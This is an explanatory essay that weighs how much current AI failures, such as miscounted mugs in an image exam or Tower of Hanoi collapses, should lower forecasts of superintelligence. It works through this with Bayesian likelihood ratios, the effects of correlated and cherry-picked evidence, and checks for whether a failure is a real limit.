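# How Much Today's AI Limitations Count as Evidence Against Eventual Superintelligence

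## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. Researchers disagree about whether and when it will come, and much of the argument starts from the limitations of current AI systems. A limitation here is a task that these systems fail at or perform unreliably. When a leading model makes a mistake that few children would make, or some skill improves slowly for a few years, critics conclude that superintelligence is far off or impossible. These arguments range from good to worthless, depending largely on what exactly the critic concludes from the failure.

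For example, in November 2026 Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can answer without any expertise. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Models from several companies get these wrong. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and on the strictest score a model gets credit for a family only if it answers every variant correctly on every attempt. The five best models averaged 85.8% on that score. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader. It scored 92.4%, so it made at least one mistake in about one family in thirteen.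 The best models can do these tasks, but not consistently. The top five got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try, and with four tries they found a correct answer in every family.

From a failure like this, people go on to conclude one of three things:

1. The present method will not reach superintelligence. (A method is a broad way of building AI, such as training a large language model on text and then by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.)
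2. Superintelligence is not near.
3. Superintelligence will never come.

Commentators often run these together. They are separate claims, and good evidence for one can be close to useless for another.

### What each conclusion would need

To show that the present method falls short, a critic needs a failure that persists despite more data, more computing power and better training, ideally with an explanation of why it persists. Kelly and colleagues offer a little evidence of such a failure. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. This hints at a weakness in how these models process images. But longer reasoning is only one remedy, and a developer might still fix the problem with different training data.

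Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, makes a much broader case against the method. Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026) reports that he has held for more than twenty years that neural networks alone are not enough, and that AI needs a hybrid of networks and explicit symbolic rules. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that superintelligence is distant. If the industry has already moved beyond pure neural networks, the expected date need not change. Marcus says that since late 2023 companies have been wrapping their models in conventional software, which he regards as such a hybrid, while telling the public a simpler story. The column cites an estimate that 98.4% of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out.

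The claim that superintelligence is not near needs evidence about how fast systems are improving and how much they still have to learn. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than the influential forecasts project, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, estimates of the probability of superintelligence in the next few years should come down. Whether language models could reach superintelligence by 2045 is a separate question, as is whether some other kind of machine could.

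"Never" is far harder to support. It needs a reason that covers every machine anyone could build, including by methods not yet invented, and a miscounted mug is not such a reason. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, for example, do offer one in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that mathematics cannot capture a system as complex as the human mind well enough for a computer to match it. But their argument would be just as strong or weak if GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%. Most prominent sceptics don't go so far. The philosopher Dan Williams, himself a sceptic, concedes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that the strongest sceptical arguments dispute the speed and scale of what is coming, but not its direction.

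If superintelligence will never come, then it isn't near and the present method won't produce it. Neither of those claims implies that it will never come, because the present method could fail while another succeeds next year, and a slow method could still produce it eventually.

An exchange from the same month shows how easily readers lose track of this. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, with the help of the company's model Claude. Elon Musk took this to show that superintelligence had arrived. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that we still have no fully self-driving cars, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and no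 robots that come close to an eight-year-old. This is a reasonable answer to Musk, because LeCun is denying that we have superintelligence today. Using the reply as a case against superintelligence in 2030 requires an added premise about how long driving and robotics will stay unsolved, and using it to argue that superintelligence will never arrive requires a much stronger one.

### Superintelligence, human-level AI and two kinds of forecast

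The usual definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest. His earlier definition, from 1998, uses the best human brains as the comparison and includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields that count. Both definitions require breadth, so a machine that is superhuman at mathematics but mediocre at most office work doesn't qualify. Musk's claim therefore fails whatever one thinks of the proof. But "virtually all" allows exceptions, so a superintelligence could in principle still make occasional mistakes when counting steaming mugs.

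Human-level AI, which many sources call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as a skilled human. This is a lower bar than superintelligence. Neither "human-level AI" nor "AGI" has an agreed threshold, as NDTV points out, and it is unclear how much physical skill either term includes. Driving a car takes perception and planning as well as control of a machine, so LeCun's examples are borderline cases of cognitive work.

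A dated forecast gives the probability that something will happen by a stated year. Many were published in late 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, now expects an "intelligence explosion" (AI systems rapidly improving AI systems) in 2027. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a system that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He also rightly complains that people who compare such dates are often talking about different things. An intelligence explosion, an automated AI researcher and a system that can do every digital task are three different milestones, and only careful forecasters say which one they mean.

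An eventual forecast gives the probability that something will ever happen, or will happen within a century or more. It can't be lower than the dated forecast for the same milestone, since anything that arrives by 2030 also arrives eventually. But it can be much higher, and it can stay the same when the dated forecast drops. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 90% chance of ever arriving. She then learns that an obstacle will take developers five years longer to clear than she had thought. Her 30% should fall sharply, while her 90% should barely change.

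### Three words for weighing evidence

The prior is the probability someone gives a claim before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. People in this debate start from very different priors. Williams argues that a prediction of the largest and fastest transformation in history within a few years deserves a low prior, because extraordinary things rarely happen. That reasoning is sensible for a claim that something enormous will happen soon, but it has much less force against a claim only that someone will build a superintelligence some day.

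The likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of evidence should move the prior. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The evidence supports the claim if the ratio is above one and counts against it if the ratio is below one. If the ratio is exactly one, the prior should stay the same, even if the evidence looks striking.

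Even if superintelligence were going to arrive in 2050, we would almost certainly expect the best model of 2026 to make occasional counting mistakes, like the one with the mugs. We would expect the same mistakes if superintelligence were never going to arrive, so the failure has a ratio close to one for the eventual forecast. The ratio is lower for a claim that superintelligence will arrive by next summer, because a system that close should make fewer such mistakes, though perhaps not none. The exam's design weakens the evidence further. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one model on a panel of five had got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so they were going to find some failures almost regardless of how good AI is in general. The failure rate of newer models on those prompts is better evidence than the existence of failures.

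### What systems can do in December 2026

The best systems now contribute to research mathematics at the highest level. Williams describes the Riemann proof as independently verified, while Kelly and colleagues, who published four days after the announcement, still call the formal version "reported". In software, leading models can finish some tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). They do worse on messier work. Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026) reports that the best model met 56.6% of the hardest criteria on 200 professional tasks built from drawings, charts, scans and spreadsheets. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, citing TechCrunch, reports that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed more than a third of their attempts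 at chores involving email, calendars and receipts. The testing nonprofit METR added tasks that call for judgment, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Results look worst in robotics. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* (2026) describes a test in which none of nine models completed any of 16 workflows while controlling a simulated robot body.

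Researchers call this pattern jagged because AI systems do well on some hard tasks and badly on some easy ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) lists counting objects in an image, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long workflows among the weak spots. Object counting was still a weak spot in DeepMind's November exam. Performance also varies within a single job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed on their own at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, but at 25% of those that involve writing the software that runs finished models. Small changes in the set-up can also affect performance. In the robot test, Claude Fable 5.2 completed five of the 16 workflows when it controlled free-floating grippers and a movable camera, but none when it had to work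 within the limits of a body's joints.

Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, explores why AI ability is so uneven through a small example, the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. He writes each solution as a string of symbols, the starting position followed by the moves, and trains a small language model to predict the next symbol, so predicting a symbol amounts to choosing a move. A model trained this way can pick up a skill by imitation, without any of the experience a person brings to the puzzle, so there is little reason to expect it to make mistakes where a person would.

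If a human adult couldn't count four mugs, we would safely infer that she couldn't prove theorems, because human abilities tend to be correlated. The same inference fails for AI. Sceptics therefore can't infer general incompetence from a silly mistake, nor can enthusiasts infer general competence from a great proof. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz, who is no sceptic about AI progress, describes a current model that solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted.

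### Who holds which view

Marcus and LeCun are critics of the current method. Both doubt that today's kind of language model will reach human-level intelligence, but both favour building something else, which suggests they think the goal is possible.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow and uneven change, with AI spreading through the economy over decades as earlier general technologies did. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he wasn't surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

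The philosopher David Thorstad and the psychologist Steven Pinker doubt that AI will set off runaway growth in intelligence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Bostrom think today's failures are weak evidence about whether AI will eventually reach superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares treat the date as hard to predict but the eventual outcome as much easier. Bostrom argued in 2014 that several routes lead to superintelligence, so a block on one leaves the others open.

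## How to turn a failure into a change of probability

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

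To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves.

Spider's Web described professional tasks with drawings and spreadsheets on which the best model met 56.6% of the hardest criteria. These tasks are a good example because they are ordinary cognitive work, which a superintelligence would have to do well. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030. (All the probabilities in this example are invented.) She thinks there is a 30% chance that the best model would still be doing this badly in 2026 if superintelligence is coming by 2030, and a 78% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.3 divided by 0.78, or about 0.38. Multiplying by this ratio lowers her odds from 0.25 to about 0.096, which is a probability of about 9%.

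Hardly anyone could estimate that 78% directly, because "not by 2030" covers both 2031 and never. It is easier to split the future into intervals and ask how likely the failure would be if superintelligence arrived in each one, or never arrived.

| When superintelligence arrives | Prior | Chance of still seeing the failure | Prior × chance | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 2030 | 20% | 0.3 | 0.060 | 9% |
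| 2031–2040 | 25% | 0.6 | 0.150 | 22% |
| 2041–2060 | 20% | 0.8 | 0.160 | 23% |
| 2061–2100 | 15% | 0.9 | 0.135 | 20% |
| Later or never | 20% | 0.9 | 0.180 | 26% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.685 | 100% |

Each posterior is the row's product divided by the total, 0.685. The chance of arrival by 2030 falls from 20% to 9%, while the chance of arrival by 2100 (the first four rows together) falls only from 80% to 74%.

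The two forecasts change by such different amounts because we would expect failures now even if superintelligence arrived much later. The last two rows both have a 0.9, so the failure doesn't change the odds of arrival in 2070 relative to never. It mostly moves probability from the earliest interval to the later ones. Even if the failure ruled out arrival by 2030, with a 0 in place of the 0.3, the chance of arrival by 2100 would still be 71%.

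To lower the eventual forecast much further, a critic would have to argue that a world on course for superintelligence in 2070 would probably have solved this task by 2026, and it is hard to think of a reason to believe that. If the chance of failure were 0.3 in each of the first four rows, the probability of arrival by 2100 would drop to 57%.

Most of the disagreement is over the 0.3 in the first row. Someone who expects steady progress will think that a system four years from superintelligence should already read a building plan properly, and will choose a low number. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research, with the remaining skills then arriving quickly, will choose a higher one. With 0.7 instead of 0.3, the chance of arrival by 2030 falls only to 18%. Two people can therefore agree on the test result and the prior but disagree about how much the result matters, because they expect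 different things to happen in the last few years before superintelligence.

### Successes have to count too

Whoever counts a failure against superintelligence must count the matching success in its favour. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, derives this from the probability axioms. For a claim H and a possible observation E,

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

The prior is the average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each outcome is. So nobody can expect a test, on average, to raise or lower their confidence.

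The table's total of 0.685 is the chance of seeing the failure, which leaves a 31.5% chance that the best model would have done well. The same calculation for that outcome gives a 44% chance of arrival by 2030 and 94% by 2100. Weighted by the chances of failure and success, 9% and 44% average to the original 20%. So a critic who subtracts 11 points after the failure would have to add 24 after a success. The success would move her further because she thought it less likely. A critic who says he knew all along that the model would fail can't treat the failure as strong evidence, because he had already allowed for it in his prior.

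Yudkowsky uses witch trials as an example of breaking the rule. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, complained in 1631 that the courts took an evil life as proof of guilt, but also a good life, since witches pretend to be good. They treated both fear and calm in a prisoner as signs of guilt too. Anyone who watched a single trial would have heard only one of each pair of arguments and could have missed the contradiction, which is why scientists write down their predictions before an experiment.

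People can easily do the same thing with AI. A critic might have cited language models' poor mathematics in 2023 as a sign that superintelligence was far away, then called the proof of the Riemann hypothesis irrelevant in 2026. An enthusiast might celebrate the proof and dismiss the steaming mugs as a quirk of image processing. Both could have avoided this by saying before the test how each result would change their forecast.

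It is fair to discount a success afterwards only if we learned something from how it was achieved. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, which some people had expected to require progress towards general intelligence. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, says the win mostly taught us that computers can master chess with techniques that don't generalise. He took AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, more seriously because its methods were fairly general. This logic seems right to me, but critics rarely accept that it also applies to failures. If chess never needed general intelligence, then the failure of computers to win at it in 1980 was never much evidence that general intelligence was far off.

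### Failures that share a cause

Critics often present a long list of failures, which is a lot of evidence if the failures are independent. With the likelihood ratio of 0.38 from the example above, ten independent failures would multiply the odds by 0.38 ten times, reducing the 20% chance of arrival by 2030 to less than 1 in 50,000.

That calculation is badly wrong if the ten failures have one cause. The ratio for the second failure should compare its probability under each claim, given that the first has happened. Suppose a model misreads images, and this makes it miscount mugs, misread neon signs and botch building plans. After the first mistake, the others are nearly certain whether superintelligence is four years away or forty, so their ratios are close to one and the posterior stays at about 9%. Most real cases fall between independent failures and failures with a single cause. If a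 second failure had an 80% chance given early arrival and a 95% chance otherwise, it would lower the 9% to about 7.5%.

The failures of 2026 may share a cause. Most of the wrong answers in DeepMind's exam came from errors in visual perception, and the professional tasks that Spider's Web described were full of drawings and scans. Nobody has shown that the same weakness caused both sets of failures. Researchers could test this by checking whether models that do badly on one test also do badly on the other, and whether a fix for one improves the other. If a better image encoder fixed both, the two failures would count mostly as one piece of evidence.

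Successes overlap in the same way. A model that tops ten mathematics benchmarks has probably shown one ability ten times. An enthusiast who counts the results as ten independent pieces of evidence makes the same mistake as a critic who counts overlapping failures separately.

### Failures and successes that someone picked

The other common error is to ignore how a result reached the reader. Critics look for failures, and companies announce successes. If a critic tries 1,000 prompts and posts the five silliest answers, those answers are weak evidence of how often the model fails, because a model that fails half the time and one that fails once in 200 attempts could both produce them. Similarly, if a company tries its model on hundreds of open problems and announces the three it solved, the solutions prove that the model can sometimes solve such a problem, but they are weak evidence of how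 it does on a typical one.

Readers can correct for selective reporting by asking how many attempts a result was drawn from. A score on every task in a fixed set is better evidence than any number of screenshots. A result is also more credible when it goes against the interests of whoever reports it. OpenAI's low estimate of how often its agents can write the software that runs finished models is more persuasive than the same figure would be from a rival, because OpenAI had more reason to leave it out.

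Some selection is unintentional. Yudkowsky points out that the first impressive tasks AI manages to do tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated, so early feats make the field look more advanced than it is. By the same reasoning, the tasks AI still can't do in 2026 will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people underestimated, like controlling a robot body. This gives sceptics a fair reason to think the remaining failures may last longer than people expect.

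### The argument that there is no fire alarm

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay argues that there will be no clear sign that human-level AI is close, though some people wait for one instead of drawing conclusions from today's failures. His fire alarm image comes from an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Five of the eight groups of three never reported the smoke. In later versions, students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky argues that smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm is, but that people leave when the alarm rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

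He expects the evidence for human-level AI to be like the smoke, open to argument until the end, and he supports this with cases from flight and nuclear energy:

- In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. The two of them flew in 1903.
- In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine".
- In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Three years later he oversaw the first one.

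Yudkowsky's explanation is that experts estimate the distance to a goal from how difficult it feels to them. Not seeing how to do something feels the same fifty years before a breakthrough as two years before. Outsiders are in a worse position, because the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed team knows. Tools also improve. In 2017, Yudkowsky guessed that one computer science graduate could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier. In terms of the odds rule, he is claiming that an expert's feeling that the goal is far away has a likelihood ratio close to one.

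He also describes a conference panel on which well-known researchers agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them, and the other said a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where it takes common sense to see what a pronoun refers to. Results then stood at 50 to 60%, and within months a paper reported about 70%, which didn't refute the prediction. Yudkowsky's question is a good one to put to anyone who is sure what AI can't do in ten years, because a model of progress that is good enough to predict ten years ahead should also be of some use for predicting two years ahead.

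The historical cases are weaker evidence than they first appear because Yudkowsky chose ones in which the experts were wrong. He accepts that people also said "decades away" when flight really was decades away. Estimating the likelihood ratio requires knowing how often experts said this when the technology was close and when it was far off, and three anecdotes can't show that. Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, largely agrees with Yudkowsky's conclusion but finds the cases less clear as evidence. Fermi's 90% confidence left a 10% chance that he was wrong, so Aird suggests that this was at most a minor failure of forecasting. Rutherford's remark is also complicated as evidence, because it provoked the physicist Leo Szilard into thinking of the chain reaction. A reader defending Yudkowsky replied that technology looks even less predictable if dismissing a discovery can prompt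 someone to make it.

A machine-learning practitioner raised a more basic objection in the discussion beneath *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, writing that absence of evidence is still weak evidence of absence. New research papers disappointed her about as often as they impressed her, and she didn't think that would happen if secret projects were far ahead of published work.

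Yudkowsky's own rule from 2007 supports her. If a striking sign would raise the probability that human-level AI is near, then its absence has to lower it. How far depends on how reliably the sign would come beforehand. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a striking sign has a 30% chance of having appeared if human-level AI is five years away, and a 10% chance if it is further off. Its absence then has a ratio of 0.7 to 0.9, which takes a prior of 20% down to about 16%. Yudkowsky is right that this is a poor reason to relax, but it isn't zero. (Years of waiting without success raise a related problem about hazard rates, the chance of arrival in each year.)

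The absence of signs is also a much weaker argument in 2026 than it was in 2017. Yudkowsky wrote that shortly before the end there might be a flood of papers in which AI met fundamental challenges at an increasing pace. Williams reports that AI systems found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software this year. He also cites METR's assessment that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate, probably in large part because of AI itself. People still disagree about what these results mean, as Yudkowsky predicted they would, but a sceptic now has to argue that they have some explanation other than approaching superintelligence.

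### Where the prior comes from

A single failure usually matters less than the prior, so two people can learn the same thing from a test and still disagree widely. With the same ratio of 0.38, someone who starts at 60% for arrival by 2030 ends at about 37%, and someone who starts at 2% ends below 1%.

Surveys of experts don't settle what prior to start from. Yudkowsky cites a 2017 study by Katja Grace and colleagues, who surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers. One group's answers gave a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable within 121 years. Another group, asked a slightly different question about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, gave 44 years. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that the first group had just answered a series of questions about particular occupations, which may have pushed its final answer later. Whatever the cause,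 a 77-year difference between versions of the questionnaire makes the survey a poor basis for a prior.

Williams's low prior comes from what he calls default scepticism, the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. This is a reasonable first step, because most predictions of imminent upheaval have been wrong, and someone with no other information should expect the next one to be wrong too.

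But the view Williams has in mind combines three predictions: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards. Vast, sudden changes have been rare in history, which counts most directly against the third prediction. A superintelligence could exist for years while regulation, the need to build factories and ordinary caution held back its effects, so a very low prior for the transformation doesn't justify an equally low prior for superintelligence itself.

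The size of the predicted change isn't a sufficient argument by itself, either. In an interview with Mounk, *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us*, Williams himself says that AI is starting a revolution at least as large as the Industrial Revolution, in a much shorter time, a claim that would have sounded crazy a decade ago. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* (2026) applies the same principle to warnings from AI companies, but adds that the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. Its example is the fear, in 1942, that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others rejected the idea because they calculated that the reaction couldn't sustain itself, not because the idea was extraordinary. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for superintelligence,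 so priors have a lot of influence here.

The update also depends on the default one starts from. Superintelligence seems extraordinary if one expects the world to stay roughly as it is, but if one expects AI to keep improving as it has for years, a sudden halt is what needs evidence. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander accuses Pinker of relying on the first default since 2019, doubting at each new generation of GPT models that AI would get much more intelligent. Alexander is arguing against Pinker, so his summary of Pinker's views needs some caution. The logic is still sound, because each time someone predicts no further progress and is wrong, we should have less confidence in that way of forecasting. Alexander's own extrapolation is that GPT-9 will be smarter than GPT-6 and some later model will be smarter than people. This supports the forecast that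 superintelligence will eventually arrive much better than it supports any particular date, since he doesn't say how many generations remain.

The evidence needed to overcome a low prior can also be calculated. Raising a probability from 1% to 50% takes a combined likelihood ratio of 99. One result that strong would be enough, but so would seven independent results that each double the odds. Sceptics who ask for extraordinary evidence should therefore combine the ordinary evidence before concluding that there isn't enough, and believers should check that the results they combine are independent.

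Many people start by assuming that superintelligence will eventually arrive. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* treats it as a matter of time, arguing that there is no barrier in principle and no reason to assume that politics will prevent it. In *Technology Forecasting*, the essayist Gwern writes that pessimists tend to fix on one route to a technology and list the steps that could fail, although any one of several routes would be enough. Three independent routes with a 30% chance each would give a 66% chance that at least one succeeds. Routes to superintelligence probably share some obstacles, which would lower that figure.

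All these starting points involve guesswork. Narayanan and Kapoor warn in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that a probability can be just a guess that looks like a measurement. They are writing about human extinction, and they approve of numerical forecasts in general, but the warning applies to anyone who quotes the 9% in the table as a finding. It is sensible to recalculate such a table with several priors and see which conclusions still hold. With any prior that leaves a fair chance of arrival after 2040, a failure in 2026 lowers the probability of early arrival far more than the probability of eventual arrival. A century of failures would be much stronger evidence against eventual arrival. One comment in the discussion of *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* points out that if nobody has built superintelligence within a hundred years, it is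 more likely that nobody can.

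## How to check that a reported failure is a real limit

The likelihood ratios so far apply only if the model really couldn't do the task. But a model can fail because the test cut its answer short or because the question had no correct answer, and such a failure is almost no evidence about superintelligence.

Psychologists dealt with this problem long before AI researchers did. They distinguish competence, what a creature knows or can do, from performance, what it does in a given situation. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that comparisons between people and machines need the same distinction. For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but in experiments they stare longer at objects floating in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected the floating ones to fall. They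 probably drop toys because they can't control their hands well.

A fairer test can also confirm that a failure is a real limit. Chimpanzees may be unable to speak English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure to learn it is much stronger evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their inability to speak.

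For AI, changing the test in this way means changing the elicitation, which is the prompts, tools, computing budget and training that researchers use to bring out a model's abilities. If the elicitation is poor, a model can fail at a task it is able to do.

### Five checks, cheapest first

1. Is the task solvable as posed?
2. Did the model have enough output length, tools and computing budget?
3. Would a person pass under the same conditions?
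4. Did the researchers test the newest model?
5. Does the failure survive rewording and further training?

The first check sounds too obvious to need stating, but a well-known paper failed it, as described below.

METR's routine is a good example of how to check whether the test setup caused a failure. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff first try a new model on a small development set, which they use to choose the software that gives the model its tools and to fix spurious failures. They then run the main test, six times per task. Afterwards they check whether the model had enough tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

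Critics often don't check how people would do on the same task. Image classifiers that had to pick from a fixed list of labels used to make seemingly absurd mistakes, such as confidently labeling certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle." People given the same restriction by Zhou and Firestone chose the machines' labels more often than chance would predict. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability "anthropofabulation." METR avoids some of this problem by generally giving its human testers the same instructions and resources as the AI agents.

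The fourth check matters because a study takes months, and developers may have replaced the models by the time it appears. (How long failures usually last is the subject of the next section.)

The fifth check, retraining the system, is the most expensive and the most informative. Image classifiers once relied on texture, so they labeled a cat with elephant skin an elephant. When Geirhos and colleagues retrained them on images in which texture no longer indicated the answer, the classifiers switched to shape. Training did not fix another failure. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network learned nothing useful from a million. Firestone considers the possible excuses for this failure, finds that none applies, and concludes that the difference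 between people and these networks is deep.

Even when a failure is real, it is easy to attribute it to the wrong feature of the system. The failing networks passed information in one direction only, and some researchers had suggested that this kind of visual reasoning needs feedback connections. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) found that feedback might not be necessary, so the proposed explanation for the failure was probably wrong.

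### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 six researchers at Apple published a paper that critics took as proof that AI models can't reason. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase a little at a time:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.
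- Checker Jumping: swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty space, in (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless her own agent is there too.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order.

The main experiments compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. These models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and each had 25 attempts at every puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

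The ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both dropped to almost zero. The collapse began at seven or eight disks on Tower of Hanoi. On River Crossing it began at only three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models wrote shorter chains of reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

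Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Claude Opus mostly wrote, pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. The boat in the larger puzzles held three people, which is too few to get six or more pairs across, and the models had scored zero for failing to solve them.

Lawsen's other main objection was about output length. At roughly 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution about 82,000, so no model could have written out the larger solutions within the limit. Some models stopped partway and wrote that they were keeping the answer short. Lawsen then asked several models for a program that would print the 15-disk solution. The models were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm result.

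This second objection explains less than the first. An eight-disk solution needs only about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the token limit. Lawsen argues that the models cut their answers short. But the revised paper by Shojaee and colleagues shows that with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 out of 255, so the models were also making mistakes. The revision also drops the impossible River Crossing puzzles and any Tower of Hanoi puzzle with more than 12 disks.

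The program is also weaker evidence than it looks. Shojaee and colleagues reply that code for this puzzle is probably in the training data, so a model could reproduce it without working anything out. That objection is fair when testing whether a model can reason through a long procedure on its own, but it matters less when judging what AI systems can get done, because a person who needed the moves for 15 disks would write a program too.

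Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the two most disputed puzzles, Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time so that output length would not limit the model, but it still failed consistently at Tower of Hanoi from about eight disks. Two copies taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks and often moving the same disks back and forth. When the researchers used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model could get 100 pairs across with a boat for four. It struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few solutions exist. It easily solved puzzles with a two-person boat, although the models Apple tested had failed there at three pairs.

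The River Crossing result mostly didn't hold up, but the Tower of Hanoi result did. The remaining disagreement is about why models fail at Tower of Hanoi. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time. It would solve five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time, and ten disks about once in 30,000 attempts. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse of reasoning, even though the model's accuracy on each move hasn't changed.

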